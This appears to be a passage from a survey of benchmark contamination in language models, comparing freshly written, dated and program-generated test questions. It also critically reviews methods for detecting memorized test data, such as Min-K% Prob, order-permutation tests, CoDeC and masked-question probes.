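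The models trained with more relevant documents did better when the test documents supported the correct answer. They did worse when there were no documents or when the documents supported a wrong answer. The researchers' explanation is that a model has less need to store knowledge in its weights if the prompt usually supplies it, so training mostly teaches the model to use the prompt.

CL-bench can't detect this problem because its contexts are always meant to be right. A model that follows an invented law because it understands the instructions gets the same score as one that would follow any text. Adding tasks that give no context or a misleading one, and that tell the model to use its own knowledge, would help distinguish the two models.

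Uzunoglu and colleagues also trained very small models on simple tasks, such as flipping a binary digit, with solved examples in the prompt. At test time, some prompts contained examples that consistently followed a wrong rule, such as leaving each digit unchanged. For this kind of task and for operations on text strings, the wrong examples did more damage to models trained with more examples. For last-digit arithmetic and a letter-shifting cipher, the number of examples made little difference.

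A model can also succeed at the digit task by copying. If the prompt contains the example "1 becomes 0" and the question is about 1, the model can repeat the example's answer without working out any rule. Similarly, a system in Continual Learning Bench could reuse an old database query that happens to fit. A test of learning therefore needs questions whose answers don't appear in the examples.

It isn't clear how far these findings apply to large models. The model in *Learning to Learn from Context* also trained heavily on documents, and its score on SimpleQA, which asks for facts without any context, dropped only from 20.9% to 20.4%. The researchers didn't report how it handled misleading documents, where Uzunoglu and colleagues found another drawback of such training.

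## Newly written and newly generated questions

A fresh test consists of questions that people or programs produced after developers had collected the model's training data, so the model can't have stored the answers to those exact questions. It may have stored answers to similar ones, though, and the new questions may be easier or harder than the old ones, so the main difficulty is deciding what to compare the scores with.

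### A new version of GSM8K

Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) created GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems designed to match GSM8K, for *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*. People wrote the problems without help from language models. The writers saw three GSM8K problems and wrote new ones that needed the same number of steps. Someone else then solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers discarded the problem if the two answers differed. Of the first 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed. The researchers later removed more problems so that the answers would be about as large as GSM8K's, which avoids part of the problem that number size caused in GSM-Symbolic.

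In a test with 19 people, participants could barely tell new GSM1k problems from GSM8K ones. Given four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k, they picked out the new one 21.8% of the time, where guessing gives 20%. In a small timed trial, another 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems in 15 minutes and 4.36 from GSM1k, which gives no sign that the new problems were harder.

The models with the largest gaps scored 8 points lower on the newly written GSM1k than on GSM8K. GSM1k has 1,205 questions and the GSM8K test set has 1,319, so for a model with about 80% accuracy, a gap of just over 3 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The largest gaps were therefore real. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families had a gap. The leading models of the time had little or none, and some Claude models did slightly better on the new problems.

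The researchers offer two explanations for the leading models' results. These models may reason well enough to solve new problems even if they trained on GSM8K, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers favor the first explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and a company is unlikely to have cleaned the data for just one of its models. But because of the ceiling effect, the lack of a gap is weak evidence about whether a model saw GSM8K in training.

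Models with a gap could still solve problems they hadn't seen. Microsoft's small Phi-2 scored 6 points lower on the new problems but still solved over half of them, about as many as a Llama 2 model more than 25 times its size. Leaked questions don't seem to explain every gap. The Llemma models had seen a few GSM8K problems in training, according to their developers, yet showed almost no gap. The researchers suggest that some developers may have trained on material similar to GSM8K, or chosen between versions of a model by their GSM8K scores.

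GSM1k's questions are no longer private. The researchers had promised to publish them once three unrelated open models reached 95%, or in June 2025 at the latest. Scale AI's leaderboard page *Math* lists the test as deprecated as of January 2025, and its dataset page *gsm1k* now offers the questions for download.

### Comparing scores before and after the cutoff

Some benchmark makers keep adding new questions. LiveCodeBench takes problems from programming contests and records when each one appeared. LiveBench draws on recent competitions, papers and news, and has delayed publishing its newest questions. MathArena tests models on problems from mathematics competitions soon after the competitions take place.

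Competitions supply few questions, however. The American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a common choice, has 30 problems a year. If a model solves 80% of them, the standard error of its score is about 7 percentage points, so one year's exam can't separate models of similar ability.

Testers can use dated questions to compare a model's accuracy on questions published before and after its training cutoff. Suppose a model with a cutoff at the end of June correctly answers 60% of the questions from January to June and 45% of those from July to December. The earlier questions may have been in its training data, or the later ones may be harder. Testing a second model with a later cutoff helps to separate these explanations.

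| Training cutoff | January–June problems | July–December problems | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| End of June | 60% | 45% | −15 points |
| End of December | 64% | 54% | −10 points |

The second model could have seen all the problems, so its 10-point drop probably reflects harder problems in the second half of the year. That leaves 5 points to attribute to exposure. The calculation assumes that the added difficulty lowers both models' scores equally and that the second model had as much chance to memorize the later problems as the earlier ones. The last assumption is doubtful because solutions and discussions take time to spread online.

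LiveCodeBench's developers reported that several models did clearly worse on problems published after the cutoff. *Test of Time* (Zhang, Dev and colleagues, 2025) examined these drops by having OpenAI's o4-mini rewrite 400 of the problems so that the same program would still solve each one. On the rewritten problems, GPT-4 and GPT-4o no longer showed a clear drop. If the newer problems had just been harder, the drop should have remained, so this result points to recall of the original wording. The rewriting may also have changed the difficulty, for example by making some confusing problems clearer.

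This also means that a model may have seen the problems even if its score doesn't drop. GPT-4 had the same training data when it answered the rewritten versions. The researchers stress this point, but other benchmark makers have drawn the opposite conclusion. *ResearchBench* (2025), which tests scientific discovery using papers from 2024, repeated its tests on the papers published after July. The scores were close to those on the full set, which the paper presents as proof that its method avoids contamination. The comparison also understates any difference between earlier and later papers, because the full set includes both. If later papers make up half of the set, a 6-point difference appears as 3 points.

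A drop can also have a cause other than memorization. Zhang, Dev and colleagues wrote multiple-choice questions about events listed on Wikipedia, and GPT-4o-mini scored 7.6 points lower on events after its training cutoff than on earlier ones. The drop was still 5.0 points after o4-mini reworded the questions. A model has no information about events after its training, so much of this drop probably reflects missing knowledge.

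Changing difficulty also makes scores from different months hard to compare. If one model scored 60% on January's questions and a newer one scores 65% on July's, July's questions may just have been easier. A tester can give July's questions to the older model, but only while it is still available. When Zhang, Dev and colleagues returned to LiveCodeBench, developers had already withdrawn two models that had shown the drop. Keeping some old questions in each new edition also helps testers compare editions, but newer models are more likely to have been trained on those questions.

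### Questions made from recent papers

Recent research papers provide a larger supply of dated material. For their main experiment, Zhang, Dev and colleagues collected 20,277 mathematics and physics papers posted between May 2023 and June 2025. They used o4-mini to turn theorems into questions that have one definite answer and need more than five steps of reasoning. One question gives the range of a sequence that only rises or only falls, and asks for an explicit bound on how soon its terms must stay close together for a while. Filtering and a manual check left 1,643 questions from 1,098 papers.

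The eight models tested had training cutoffs between October 2023 and January 2025. If the models were recalling the papers, accuracy should drop after each model's cutoff. On the physics questions, accuracy rose for all eight. The table shows four of these models.

| Model | Training cutoff | Before cutoff | After cutoff | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | October 2023 | 21.1% | 22.7% | +1.6 points |
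| Llama 3.3 70B | December 2023 | 15.1% | 15.5% | +0.4 points |
| o4-mini | June 2024 | 36.8% | 40.5% | +3.7 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 33.3% | 39.2% | +5.9 points |

Accuracy rose by an average of 3.6 points in physics and about 0.8 in mathematics, or 2.2 points across both subjects. The researchers report the overall rise as statistically significant, but their calculation treats the models as independent even though they all answered the same questions.

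The researchers then made fill-in-the-blank questions from the papers' abstracts. A model that has memorized an abstract can fill in the missing words directly. On 400 of the papers, accuracy fell by 0.7 to 2.3 points after the cutoff for all three models tested. For three older models, it fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points on a set of papers from RealMath, an earlier benchmark of the same kind. Zhang, Dev and colleagues conclude that how a tester builds questions determines whether a drop appears, even when the source material is the same.

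The conclusion is plausible, but the evidence from their own papers is weak. With five blanks in each of 400 abstracts, differences of 0.7 to 2.3 points could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the rise on the theorem questions may have occurred because the growing number of papers includes more with trivial results, which would make the later questions easier. If so, that trend could have hidden a small advantage on the papers the models had seen.

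Another experiment supports this more directly. The researchers chose 40 papers from the published training data of OLMo 2, an earlier Allen Institute model, and estimated which of 10,000 training documents most influenced the model's answers. For the fill-in-the-blank questions, the source paper ranked first 77.5% of the time and was always in the top three. For the questions written by o4-mini, it ranked first 17.5% of the time and in the top three 25% of the time. This difference fits the idea that the rewritten questions are harder to answer by recalling the text, though some of it may arise because fill-in-the-blank questions repeat the paper's wording.

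A question generated from an old paper has new wording, but its answer may already be in the model's training data, which counts as contamination. Only papers published after the model's training cutoff avoid this, and even those may restate results from earlier talks or drafts.

The method also favors a narrow kind of mathematics. Only about 5% of the papers produced usable questions, since many important results don't have a single short answer. o4-mini also wrote the questions, graded the answers and took the test. It had the highest physics scores of the eight models, and it is unclear how much its other two roles helped. The researchers read 500 wrong answers and attributed 42% of them to misreading the question, but some of those questions may have been unclear.

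### Questions generated by a program

A program can generate questions without any source text, calculate the answers, and change much more of a question than the names and numbers that a template varies. *BeyondBench* (Srivastava, Hussain and colleagues, 2025) includes 44 tasks of this kind, from adding lists of numbers to solving Sudokus. The paper appeared at ICLR, a major machine-learning conference, in 2026.

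One task is the *n*-queens puzzle. The model has to place *n* queens on an *n*-by-*n* chessboard so that no two share a row, column or diagonal. An answer can be written as a list of columns, one per row. On a 4-by-4 board, 2, 4, 1, 3 is correct. The solver checks every pair of rows *i* and *j*, whose queens are in columns *x*ᵢ and *x*ⱼ, against two conditions:

*x*ᵢ ≠ *x*ⱼ and |*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ| ≠ |*i* − *j*|.

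In the generated queens puzzles, an answer lists the column of the queen in each row. No two queens may share a column or a diagonal, so 1, 2, 4, 3 fails because the first two queens are one row and one column apart. A solver finds every valid arrangement in advance, and a model gets credit for any of them. The 4-by-4 board has two, which are 2, 4, 1, 3 and 3, 1, 4, 2, and the 8-by-8 board has 92. The program discards any puzzle that has no solution.

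Srivastava and colleagues argue that memorizing the answers is practically impossible because each task has more than 10¹⁵ versions. If the training data contained 10¹² of them, a randomly drawn version would appear there only one time in a thousand.

That argument works for adding random lists of numbers, but not for every task. In the appendix, *n*-queens boards start empty, so there is only one puzzle for each board size, and a model can pass by remembering one arrangement from a textbook. The main text mentions optional starting constraints, which would create more puzzles. A similar problem affects the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs. The main text gives the number of versions as more than 10¹⁸, while the appendix, where every puzzle starts with all the disks on one peg, gives it as "over 288".

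The paper reports results for 101 models. GPT-5 scored 71.7% on the ten hardest tasks, and the best open model, GPT-OSS-120B, scored 59.4%. But GPT-5 could use tools such as a program interpreter in that comparison. A separate experiment gave both models the same tools, with these results on the hardest tasks:

| Model | No tools | Running code | All tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 50.3% | 67.2% | 71.8% |
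| GPT-OSS-120B | 59.6% | 67.2% | 71.4% |

The 12-point lead disappears when both models have all the tools and becomes a 9-point deficit when neither has any. On *n*-queens, GPT-5 solved 28.1% without tools and 72.3% when it could run code, so it could usually write a program to search for an arrangement but couldn't carry out the search reliably in text.

The researchers also report that accuracy collapses once puzzles reach a certain size. Most open models could solve the Tower of Hanoi with three to five disks but failed with six or more. The researchers interpret this as a lack of systematic reasoning, but occasional wrong moves can also cause such a collapse. The puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with *n* disks, and one wrong move spoils the solution. A solver that gets each move right 99% of the time would finish 73% of five-disk puzzles and 28% of seven-disk puzzles.

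Automatically checked tests can still have faults. In one task, the model has to continue sequences in which each number is, for example, three times the last. GPT-5, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro all scored exactly 60%, with a standard deviation of 48.99 points, and no model did better. A model would have exactly these figures if it got full marks on three-fifths of the sequence types and zero on the rest. The share of answers in the required format was also 60% for almost every model. The most likely explanation is that the checking program failed to read any answers to two-fifths of the sequence types. This would have lowered the best models' overall scores on the five medium tasks by 8 points.

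Developers can also train a model on generated questions. Srivastava and colleagues fine-tuned five models on 66,000 of them and tested the models on different ones. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B.

| Tasks | Before practice | After practice |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 61.6% | 89.2% |
| Medium | 30.3% | 68.4% |
| Hard | 16.4% | 28.6% |

The researchers regard this as genuine learning because none of the test questions were in the training set. That is fair if the aim is to measure skill at these particular tasks. But the gain could be shallow generalization that doesn't help a model with unfamiliar problems, and the study includes no related benchmark to show whether the skill carries over. Practice helped less on the hard tasks, but it still raised accuracy there by three-quarters of its original level.

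Generated questions also stay fresh only if testers keep generating new ones. A program's random choices depend on a starting number called a seed, and the same seed always produces the same questions. The paper publishes the seed for its main results, 42, so that others can repeat them, but this also lets anyone generate the test questions and train on them. Testers can keep the test fresh by choosing a new seed for each evaluation and publishing it only afterwards.

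### Keeping the questions secret

Keeping new questions private protects them for longer, but testing a commercial model means sending them to its developer. Zhang, Da and colleagues thought developers were unlikely to train on the GSM1k questions, but kept a small reserve of unused problems in case of a leak. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from finding faults like the one in the number sequences. Publishing the questions on a fixed date, as the researchers promised to do with GSM1k, lets others check them once secrecy matters less.

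Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked at whether private benchmarks remain useful for longer. They studied saturation, the point at which the top models score so close to the maximum that a benchmark can no longer tell them apart. For each of 60 benchmarks, they calculated

saturation index = exp(−((*s*₁ − *s*₅) / *SE*)²),

where *s*₁ and *s*₅ are the scores of the best and fifth-best models and *SE* is the standard error of the difference between them. The index is close to 1 when the five models are practically tied and close to 0 when they are clearly different. By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. The 4 private benchmarks did no better than the 56 public ones, and the researchers advise benchmark makers not to rely on secrecy alone.

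Four private benchmarks are too few to support much of a conclusion. About half of all the benchmarks were saturated, so even if none of the four had been, that result would occur by chance about one time in 16 (0.5⁴).

The classification also depends heavily on how the researchers calculate the standard error. To keep large benchmarks from dominating the results, they use the square root of the number of questions instead of the number itself. Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 questions, the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best scores 90%. With this adjustment, the standard error is 4 points and the index is 0.78, which counts as high saturation. With the full number of questions, the standard error is 0.4 points and the index is almost zero. When the researchers removed the adjustment, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% of them stayed in the same category.

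Saturation is different from contamination. The top models may all score 97% because they have memorized the questions or because they can do the task. A private benchmark can saturate as quickly as a public one and still be more useful, because its high scores are better evidence of ability. But developers can still practise on similar questions, and the researchers suspect that this repeated optimization is one reason older benchmarks tend to be more saturated. They found some signs that expert-written benchmarks resist saturation better than crowdsourced ones, but the crowdsourced benchmarks in the comparison were older on average.

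### Problems nobody has solved

An open research problem is the extreme case of a fresh question, because it has no published answer. The unit distance problem was one example, and the Exponential Time Hypothesis was another. The hypothesis was about 3-SAT, the task of deciding whether a list of conditions on true-or-false variables can all hold at once, when each condition involves up to three variables. It was that every method for solving 3-SAT takes time that grows exponentially with the number of variables.

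OpenAI released an AI-generated refutation of the exponential time hypothesis on October 26, 2026, along with a computer-checked proof. Many results about the difficulty of other problems had assumed the hypothesis or a stronger version of it, as the computer scientist Lance Fortnow recounts in *The Exponential Time Refutation*. OpenAI's system therefore can't have found the answer in the literature, and a system that repeated the usual assumption would have got it wrong. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* describes a separate refutation. An internal Claude model found the central algorithm without human input on October 16, ten days before OpenAI's release, so the model can't have learned it from OpenAI's published proof.

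Solving an open problem is strong evidence that a model didn't recall a finished solution. It doesn't show how much the model relied on published techniques, but human mathematicians rely on those too. Open problems make a poor benchmark because nobody knows in advance how hard they are, each can be solved for the first time only once, and companies have little reason to announce the ones their models failed to solve. They can show that a system can produce something new, but not how often it succeeds.

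An AI system may have been exposed to unpublished ideas even when its solution is new. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow. About 10,000 AI agents found it in 88 hours. The computer-checked proof shows that the equations can produce infinite speeds when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid.

Live Science reported on a dispute over credit that month in *Why would you ruin your career?* The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about unpublished work by him and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work. Buckmaster had also used OpenAI's coding tool in the preceding two months, but OpenAI says those prompts could not have influenced its model.

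The proof is correct whether Buckmaster or OpenAI is right, but their disagreement affects what the proof shows about the system. If Buckmaster is right, the agents may have started with an approach that experts had already found promising. Carrying it out would still have taken a great deal of reasoning, but choosing it would be weaker evidence of the system's own ability. If OpenAI is right, the result is better evidence that the system can find an approach as well as carry it out.

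A training cutoff can't establish whether an idea came from the AI agents, because people can pass the idea on in their instructions after training has ended. Outsiders would need to see those instructions, the material the agents could look up and any user conversations in the training data. The same problem arises when people and AI collaborate. Terence Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity* describes a proof that Buckmaster and Alpöge released on November 20, which doesn't need an outside force. They had extensive help from AI, and outsiders can't tell from the finished proof alone which ideas came from the models.

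## Looking for signs of memorization in a trained model

A tester can also look for traces of a benchmark in a trained model. The methods depend on whether the tester has access to the training data, the model's token probabilities, or only its output text.

### Searching the training data

A tester who has the training data can check directly whether it contains the benchmark's text. The usual measure is overlap, the share of a question's short token sequences that also occur in the data. For example, a 32-token question contains 20 sequences of 13 consecutive tokens (tokens 1 to 13, 2 to 14 and so on). If 3 of them occur in the training data, the overlap is 15%.

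The tester also has to choose a threshold for overlap, because unrelated texts share phrases. Duan, Suri and colleagues (2024) measured this in *Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?*, using texts that were not in the training data of the open Pythia models. Between 32% and 41% of the seven-word runs in unseen Wikipedia articles, arXiv papers and medical papers occurred somewhere in the training data. For GitHub code, the figure was 77%. A low threshold therefore flags text that was not in the training data. Even a strict search misses most semantic duplicates, as the search of Olmo 3's data showed.

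Most developers don't publish their training data, so Reddy and Karmakar searched the web instead. They took nine questions from each MMLU subject, 513 in all. They flagged a question if more than 30% of its eight-word runs appeared in the top five search results along with the correct answer. This flagged 13.8% of the questions. The rate for philosophy was 66.7%, but that is only six of nine questions.

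A web search can show that a question was available, but it can't show that any model trained on it. The researchers estimate that contamination raised accuracy on science and mathematics questions by 5.4 points. They calculated this by multiplying the accuracy by the share of flagged questions and a fixed factor of 0.4, and did not compare how models did on flagged and unflagged questions.

### Unusually confident predictions

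Training raises the probability of each token in the training text, so a model should assign higher probabilities to a text it was trained on than to a new one. Membership inference methods use such signs to decide whether a particular text was in the training data.

One of the best known is Min-K% Prob, which Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*. It looks only at the tokens the model found least likely, on the theory that an unseen text usually contains a few words that surprise the model. The score is

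Min-K% Prob = (1/*E*) × Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | *x*₁, …, *x*ᵢ₋₁),

where the sum covers the *k*% of tokens with the lowest probabilities and *E* is the number of those tokens. The researchers set *k* to 20. In a text of ten tokens, the score is then the average for the two least likely ones. If their probabilities are 0.1 and 0.2, the score is −1.96. If they are 0.001 and 0.05, it is −4.95, and the text is more likely to be new to the model.

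Researchers usually rate such methods by their AUC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen seen text gets a higher score than a randomly chosen unseen one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Min-K% Prob had an average AUC of 0.72 on a set of Wikipedia articles about events. The seen articles dated from before 2017, and the unseen ones were about events from 2023 onwards.

### Matching the seen and unseen texts

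That difference in dates matters because a model may assign a lower probability to a recent article simply because it mentions new people and events. Duan and colleagues tested this with the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model. They first compared seen and unseen Wikipedia articles from the same period, then replaced the unseen ones with articles created in or after August 2023. The table shows the AUC for Min-K% Prob and for a method that corrects for how well a second model predicts each text.

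| Unseen articles | Min-K% Prob | Comparison with a second model |
|---|---|---|
| Same period as the seen ones | 0.52 | 0.58 |
| August 2023 or later | 0.72 | 0.80 |

Min-K% Prob did barely better than guessing when the training and non-training texts came from the same period. Duan and colleagues tested five methods on several kinds of text, and none reached an AUC above 0.6 except on GitHub code.

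*SoK* (2024), a review of this research, trained a simple classifier to tell texts seen in training from unseen ones by their words alone, without using the language model. The classifier revealed strong differences between the two groups in all six datasets examined. A detection method can therefore do well on such datasets without detecting any memorization.

Once the texts match, detection is hard for two main reasons. Developers usually train a model on most of its data only about once, so a single document has little effect on the weights. Duan and colleagues found that detection improved when models were trained on the same data more times. Unseen text also overlaps with seen text, since a new article repeats many phrases from old ones.

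Methods that use more computation can do better. *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models* (2025) reports that one such method easily beat guessing on pretrained models. The method requires training additional models for comparison, which is rarely practical for someone checking a large commercial model.

The most careful recent test is *OLMo-Detect* (Shi, Xiang and colleagues, 2026). It used OLMo 2, whose training data is public, and matched seen and unseen texts in vocabulary and, where possible, in date and quality. A classifier using only the words could not tell the two sets apart better than chance. The best of the 18 detection methods had an average AUC of 0.68. One of these top methods was among the oldest and simplest. It divides the model's loss on a text by the text's compressed size.

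However, GSM8K was much easier to detect. The methods that worked reasonably well overall had an average AUC of 0.88 on its questions, and some methods came close to 1 on the largest models. The AUC for ordinary mathematical web pages was only 0.57, so the subject doesn't explain the difference. Repetition doesn't seem to explain it either. Each GSM8K question appeared about six times in the training data, but general web pages appeared nine times and were still hard to detect.

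This is encouraging for anyone checking a benchmark, but a question that leaked once early in training might leave a weaker trace. The tester also needs similar questions that the model has certainly not seen, which are often hard to find.

### A preference for the published order

Oren, Meister and colleagues (2023), in *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models*, avoid the need for unseen questions by comparing the probability a model assigns to a benchmark with the probability it assigns to shuffled copies. The order of questions in a benchmark is usually arbitrary, so a model that assigns a higher probability to the published order than to other orders has probably seen the file.

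Suppose a file contains questions A, B and C. The tester joins them into one text in each of the six possible orders and has the model calculate the log-probability of each text.

| Order | ABC | ACB | BAC | BCA | CAB | CBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability | −118 | −121 | −124 | −122 | −125 | −123 |

The published order, ABC, comes out as the most likely. This would happen by chance one time in six, so it is weak evidence of memorization. With five questions there are 120 orders, and the published one would rank first by chance less than 1% of the time.

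A real benchmark has far too many orders to try, so the tester samples some at random and calculates

*p* = (*b* + 1)/(*m* + 1),

where *m* is the number of shuffled copies and *b* is the number that the model finds more likely than the published order. If 2 of 99 shuffled copies beat the published order, *p* is 0.03. A model that had never seen the file would produce a result this extreme only 3% of the time.

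This basic version needs a very large number of shuffles to give very strong evidence, so Oren and colleagues also split the benchmark into about 50 groups of neighboring questions. For each group, they compare the published order with the average of its shuffled versions. They then test whether the published order does better across the groups.

The method was tested on a 1.4-billion-parameter model trained on Wikipedia text with ten test sets mixed in. It detected all seven sets that appeared at least 10 times and none of the three that appeared once. In a further experiment, detection became reliable at around four copies.

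Oren and colleagues then tested four public models on eight benchmarks, with a fifth model, trained only on medical papers, as a control. They found little sign that the models had seen the benchmark files repeatedly. The clearest exception was Mistral 7B on ARC-Easy, with a *p*-value of 0.001, which they consider borderline because they ran so many tests.

For GSM8K, Mistral 7B's *p*-value was 0.507, which is no evidence of contamination. Yet nearly every Mistral model did worse on the newly written GSM1k questions than on GSM8K. The two results are compatible because the order test detects only whole files in their published order. It can miss questions that were scattered across different web pages, reworded or shuffled before training. It can also give a false alarm if the published order is meaningful, for example if similar questions are next to each other. The researchers suspect this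 of at least 14 of MMLU's subject files.

### Adding an example from the same dataset

Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, present a method called CoDeC. It measures how confidently a model predicts a text, puts another text from the same dataset in front of it, and measures again. The score is the share of texts for which the added example *lowers* the model's confidence:

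CoDeC score = (number of texts with Δ < 0) / (number of texts),

where Δ is the average log-probability per token with the example minus the average without it. If the example lowers confidence for 870 of 1,000 texts, the score is 87%.

An example usually helps with an unfamiliar dataset because it shows the model what kind of text to expect. When Zawalski and colleagues tested a Pythia model that had not trained on GSM8K, putting a problem about ticket prices before one about a school class made most words of the second problem more likely. If the model has already trained on the dataset, the example adds little information, and they argue that it can also interfere with recall. The same model had trained on arXiv papers, and putting one physics abstract before another made nearly every word of the second less likely.

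CoDeC separated seen from unseen datasets with an AUC of 99.9%, compared with 78.5% for Min-K% Prob. These figures are for whole datasets, which are easier to classify than single texts. CoDeC scored nearly all the seen datasets above 80% and nearly all the unseen ones below 60%.

But the seen and unseen datasets also differ in date and style. The seen datasets included Wikipedia, GitHub and arXiv, while the unseen ones were more recent and included benchmarks, product reviews and a company's internal chat log. A better control is to test the same dataset before and after a model trains on it. When the researchers fine-tuned four models on various datasets, the scores rose above 90% every time. This is good evidence that CoDeC responds to training, at least when the training is concentrated on one dataset.

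In another test, the researchers used problems from different years of an annual mathematics competition, which are presumably more alike in style. For six models, the median score was 5 to 15 points lower on problems from the years after the models' training period. This difference is much smaller than the one between seen and unseen datasets in the main experiment.

A high CoDeC score also doesn't show that a model was trained on the benchmark's own questions. A model fine-tuned on part of MMLU had high CoDeC scores on MMLU questions it hadn't been trained on, and training on paraphrases had a similar effect. Zawalski and colleagues consider this an advantage, since training on similar material can also make a benchmark score misleading. But as a result, CoDeC can't distinguish a leak from legitimate training on the same type of question.

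Results from *OLMo-Detect* raise a further doubt about CoDeC. One of its 18 methods, ReCaLL, also adds text to the prompt, on the assumption that this worsens the model's predictions more for texts it has seen. On GSM8K, ReCaLL's AUC was 0.10, so it nearly always ranked seen and unseen questions the wrong way round. Shi, Xiang and colleagues think the added problem served as a useful demonstration, because GSM8K questions have such a rigid format. CoDeC calculates its score differently, so it may not fail in this way. Running it on the matched GSM8K questions would show whether it does.

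CoDeC also fails on one model, GPT-OSS-20B. The model scores above 99% on every dataset, apparently because post-training has made it so likely to start a chat or a chain of reasoning that it no longer predicts ordinary text normally.

### Hiding part of a question

If a service returns only text, a tester can hide part of a published question and ask the model to fill it in. In March 2026, Reddy and Karmakar did this with the same 513 MMLU questions and six models. In one task, they hid a wrong answer option, told the model which option was correct, and asked for the exact wording of the hidden one. In the other, they hid the longest important word in the question.

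One test hid an answer option or a word, and flagged the question if the model produced at least half the words of the hidden option or the exact hidden word. On average, it flagged 72.5% of the questions.

| Model | Flagged | Hidden word, exact | Option, at least half | Option, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 76.6% | 0.0% | 76.6% | 0.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 76.4% | 60.0% | 43.5% | 19.9% |
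| Qwen3-235B | 73.7% | 57.8% | 42.7% | 21.4% |
| GPT-4o | 72.9% | 62.1% | 37.6% | 15.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 69.6% | 54.3% | 37.0% | 13.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 66.1% | 50.0% | 37.6% | 15.0% |

The researchers conclude that the models have memorized the vast majority of these questions, based on a comparison with random guessing, which would almost never find the right word. But a model can often work out the missing part. Anyone who knows some biology can fill the gap in "Which organ makes ___ to lower blood sugar?" If three of the options are 10, 20 and 40, then 30 is a good guess for the fourth. The study had no unseen questions for comparison, so we can't tell how many successes came from memory. A tester could find out by hiding parts of newly written questions in the same way.

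Exact matches on wrong options are better evidence of memorization, particularly when the options are long and oddly worded. Exact matches with long published bug fixes in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, are also good evidence because such fixes are hard to guess word for word.

DeepSeek-R1 never produced an exact match, yet it had by far the most partial ones. A fault in the test seems a more likely explanation than Reddy and Karmakar's suggestion that the model stores the meaning of questions without their wording. DeepSeek-R1 writes long answers, and a long answer can contain most of the words of a hidden option without matching it exactly. In a related experiment with ordinary multiple-choice questions, it scored only 29%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing and far below GPT-4o-mini's 53%. The low score also suggests that the scoring program misread its answers.

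### Text that is predictable anyway

Researchers who study whether models leak private or copyrighted text face a similar problem. They often call a passage memorized if the model, given the opening, is likely to produce the rest exactly as it appears in the training data. But some continuations are likely after almost any opening.

Tiwari, Trachtenberg and Suh (2026), in *A Prior-Aware Metric for Efficiently Distinguishing Memorization from Generalization*, propose a way to allow for this. They count a continuation *s* as memorized after an opening *p* only if

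*P*(*s* | *p*) > *m* and *P*(*s* | *p*) / *P*(*s*) > *n*.

Here *P*(*s* | *p*) is the probability of the continuation after its own opening, and *P*(*s*) is its average probability after 5,000 passages chosen at random from the training data. The thresholds *m* and *n* depend on the model and the length of the text. Suppose a name has a probability of 0.3 after its own opening. If it averages 0.15 after random passages, the ratio of *P*(*s* | *p*) to *P*(*s*) is only 2, and the name is probably common. If it averages 0.0001, the ratio is 3,000, which suggests that this particular opening makes the name likely.

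In the largest LLaMA and OPT models tested, between 55% and 90% of the passages that met the usual definition of memorization failed this stricter one. The share was highest for short names of people, places and organizations. Even among passages that occurred only once in the training data, around 40% failed.

To check their measure, Tiwari and colleagues retrained a very small model without each of 50 passages in turn. They compared each passage's score with how much the model's predictions depended on having seen that passage. The correlation was 0.71, so the measure, which takes less compute than retraining, ranks passages fairly well but isn't an exact substitute.

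A low ratio doesn't prove that the model reasoned its way to the words, because it may have memorized a common phrase from thousands of documents. The researchers tested only base models and warn that post-training could distort the estimate of what is common. Still, their results suggest that the 72.5% figure for masked MMLU questions could greatly overstate memorization.

### Exposure and the score

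A positive result from any of these methods shows, at best, that the model was exposed to a question or something like it, not that it needed this exposure to answer correctly. In Olmo 3's case, the model that was trained without the leaked GSM8K questions even did better on the benchmark.

The March 2026 study contains a similar mismatch. GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B had similar shares of flagged questions in the masking test. But when Reddy and Karmakar reworded about 100 other MMLU questions, Llama's accuracy fell by 13.6 points and GPT-4o's rose by 8.9. Some of this difference is probably due to chance because there were so few questions, but the result doesn't support the idea that more flags mean a more inflated score.

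A negative result is weak evidence too, because a model trained on the benchmark may still pass every check. Rewording can hide the signs of exposure. *Detecting Pretraining Data in Large Language Models from a Free-Energy Perspective* (2026) reports average AUCs for Min-K% Prob of 0.56 to 0.62 on original texts, depending on their length, and 0.53 to 0.58 on paraphrases. Shi, Ajith and colleagues had found almost no difference between the two, so the size of the effect seems to depend on the models and texts. Later training can also weaken the signs, since models gradually forget early training data.

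### Which documents support an answer

Influence studies come closer to showing whether exposure mattered by estimating how a model's answer would change if training had put more or less emphasis on a particular document. Researchers can measure this directly by retraining the model without the document, as Tiwari and colleagues did with their very small model. For larger models, researchers estimate the effect from the model's weights and the way each document would have changed them.

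Ruis and colleagues used this method and found that documents containing the answer almost never influenced mathematical answers. A document that influenced one mathematical question also often had a similar influence on others of the same type, but different factual questions mostly depended on different documents. If a model had stored a separate answer to each mathematical problem, the influential documents should have differed from problem to problem as well.

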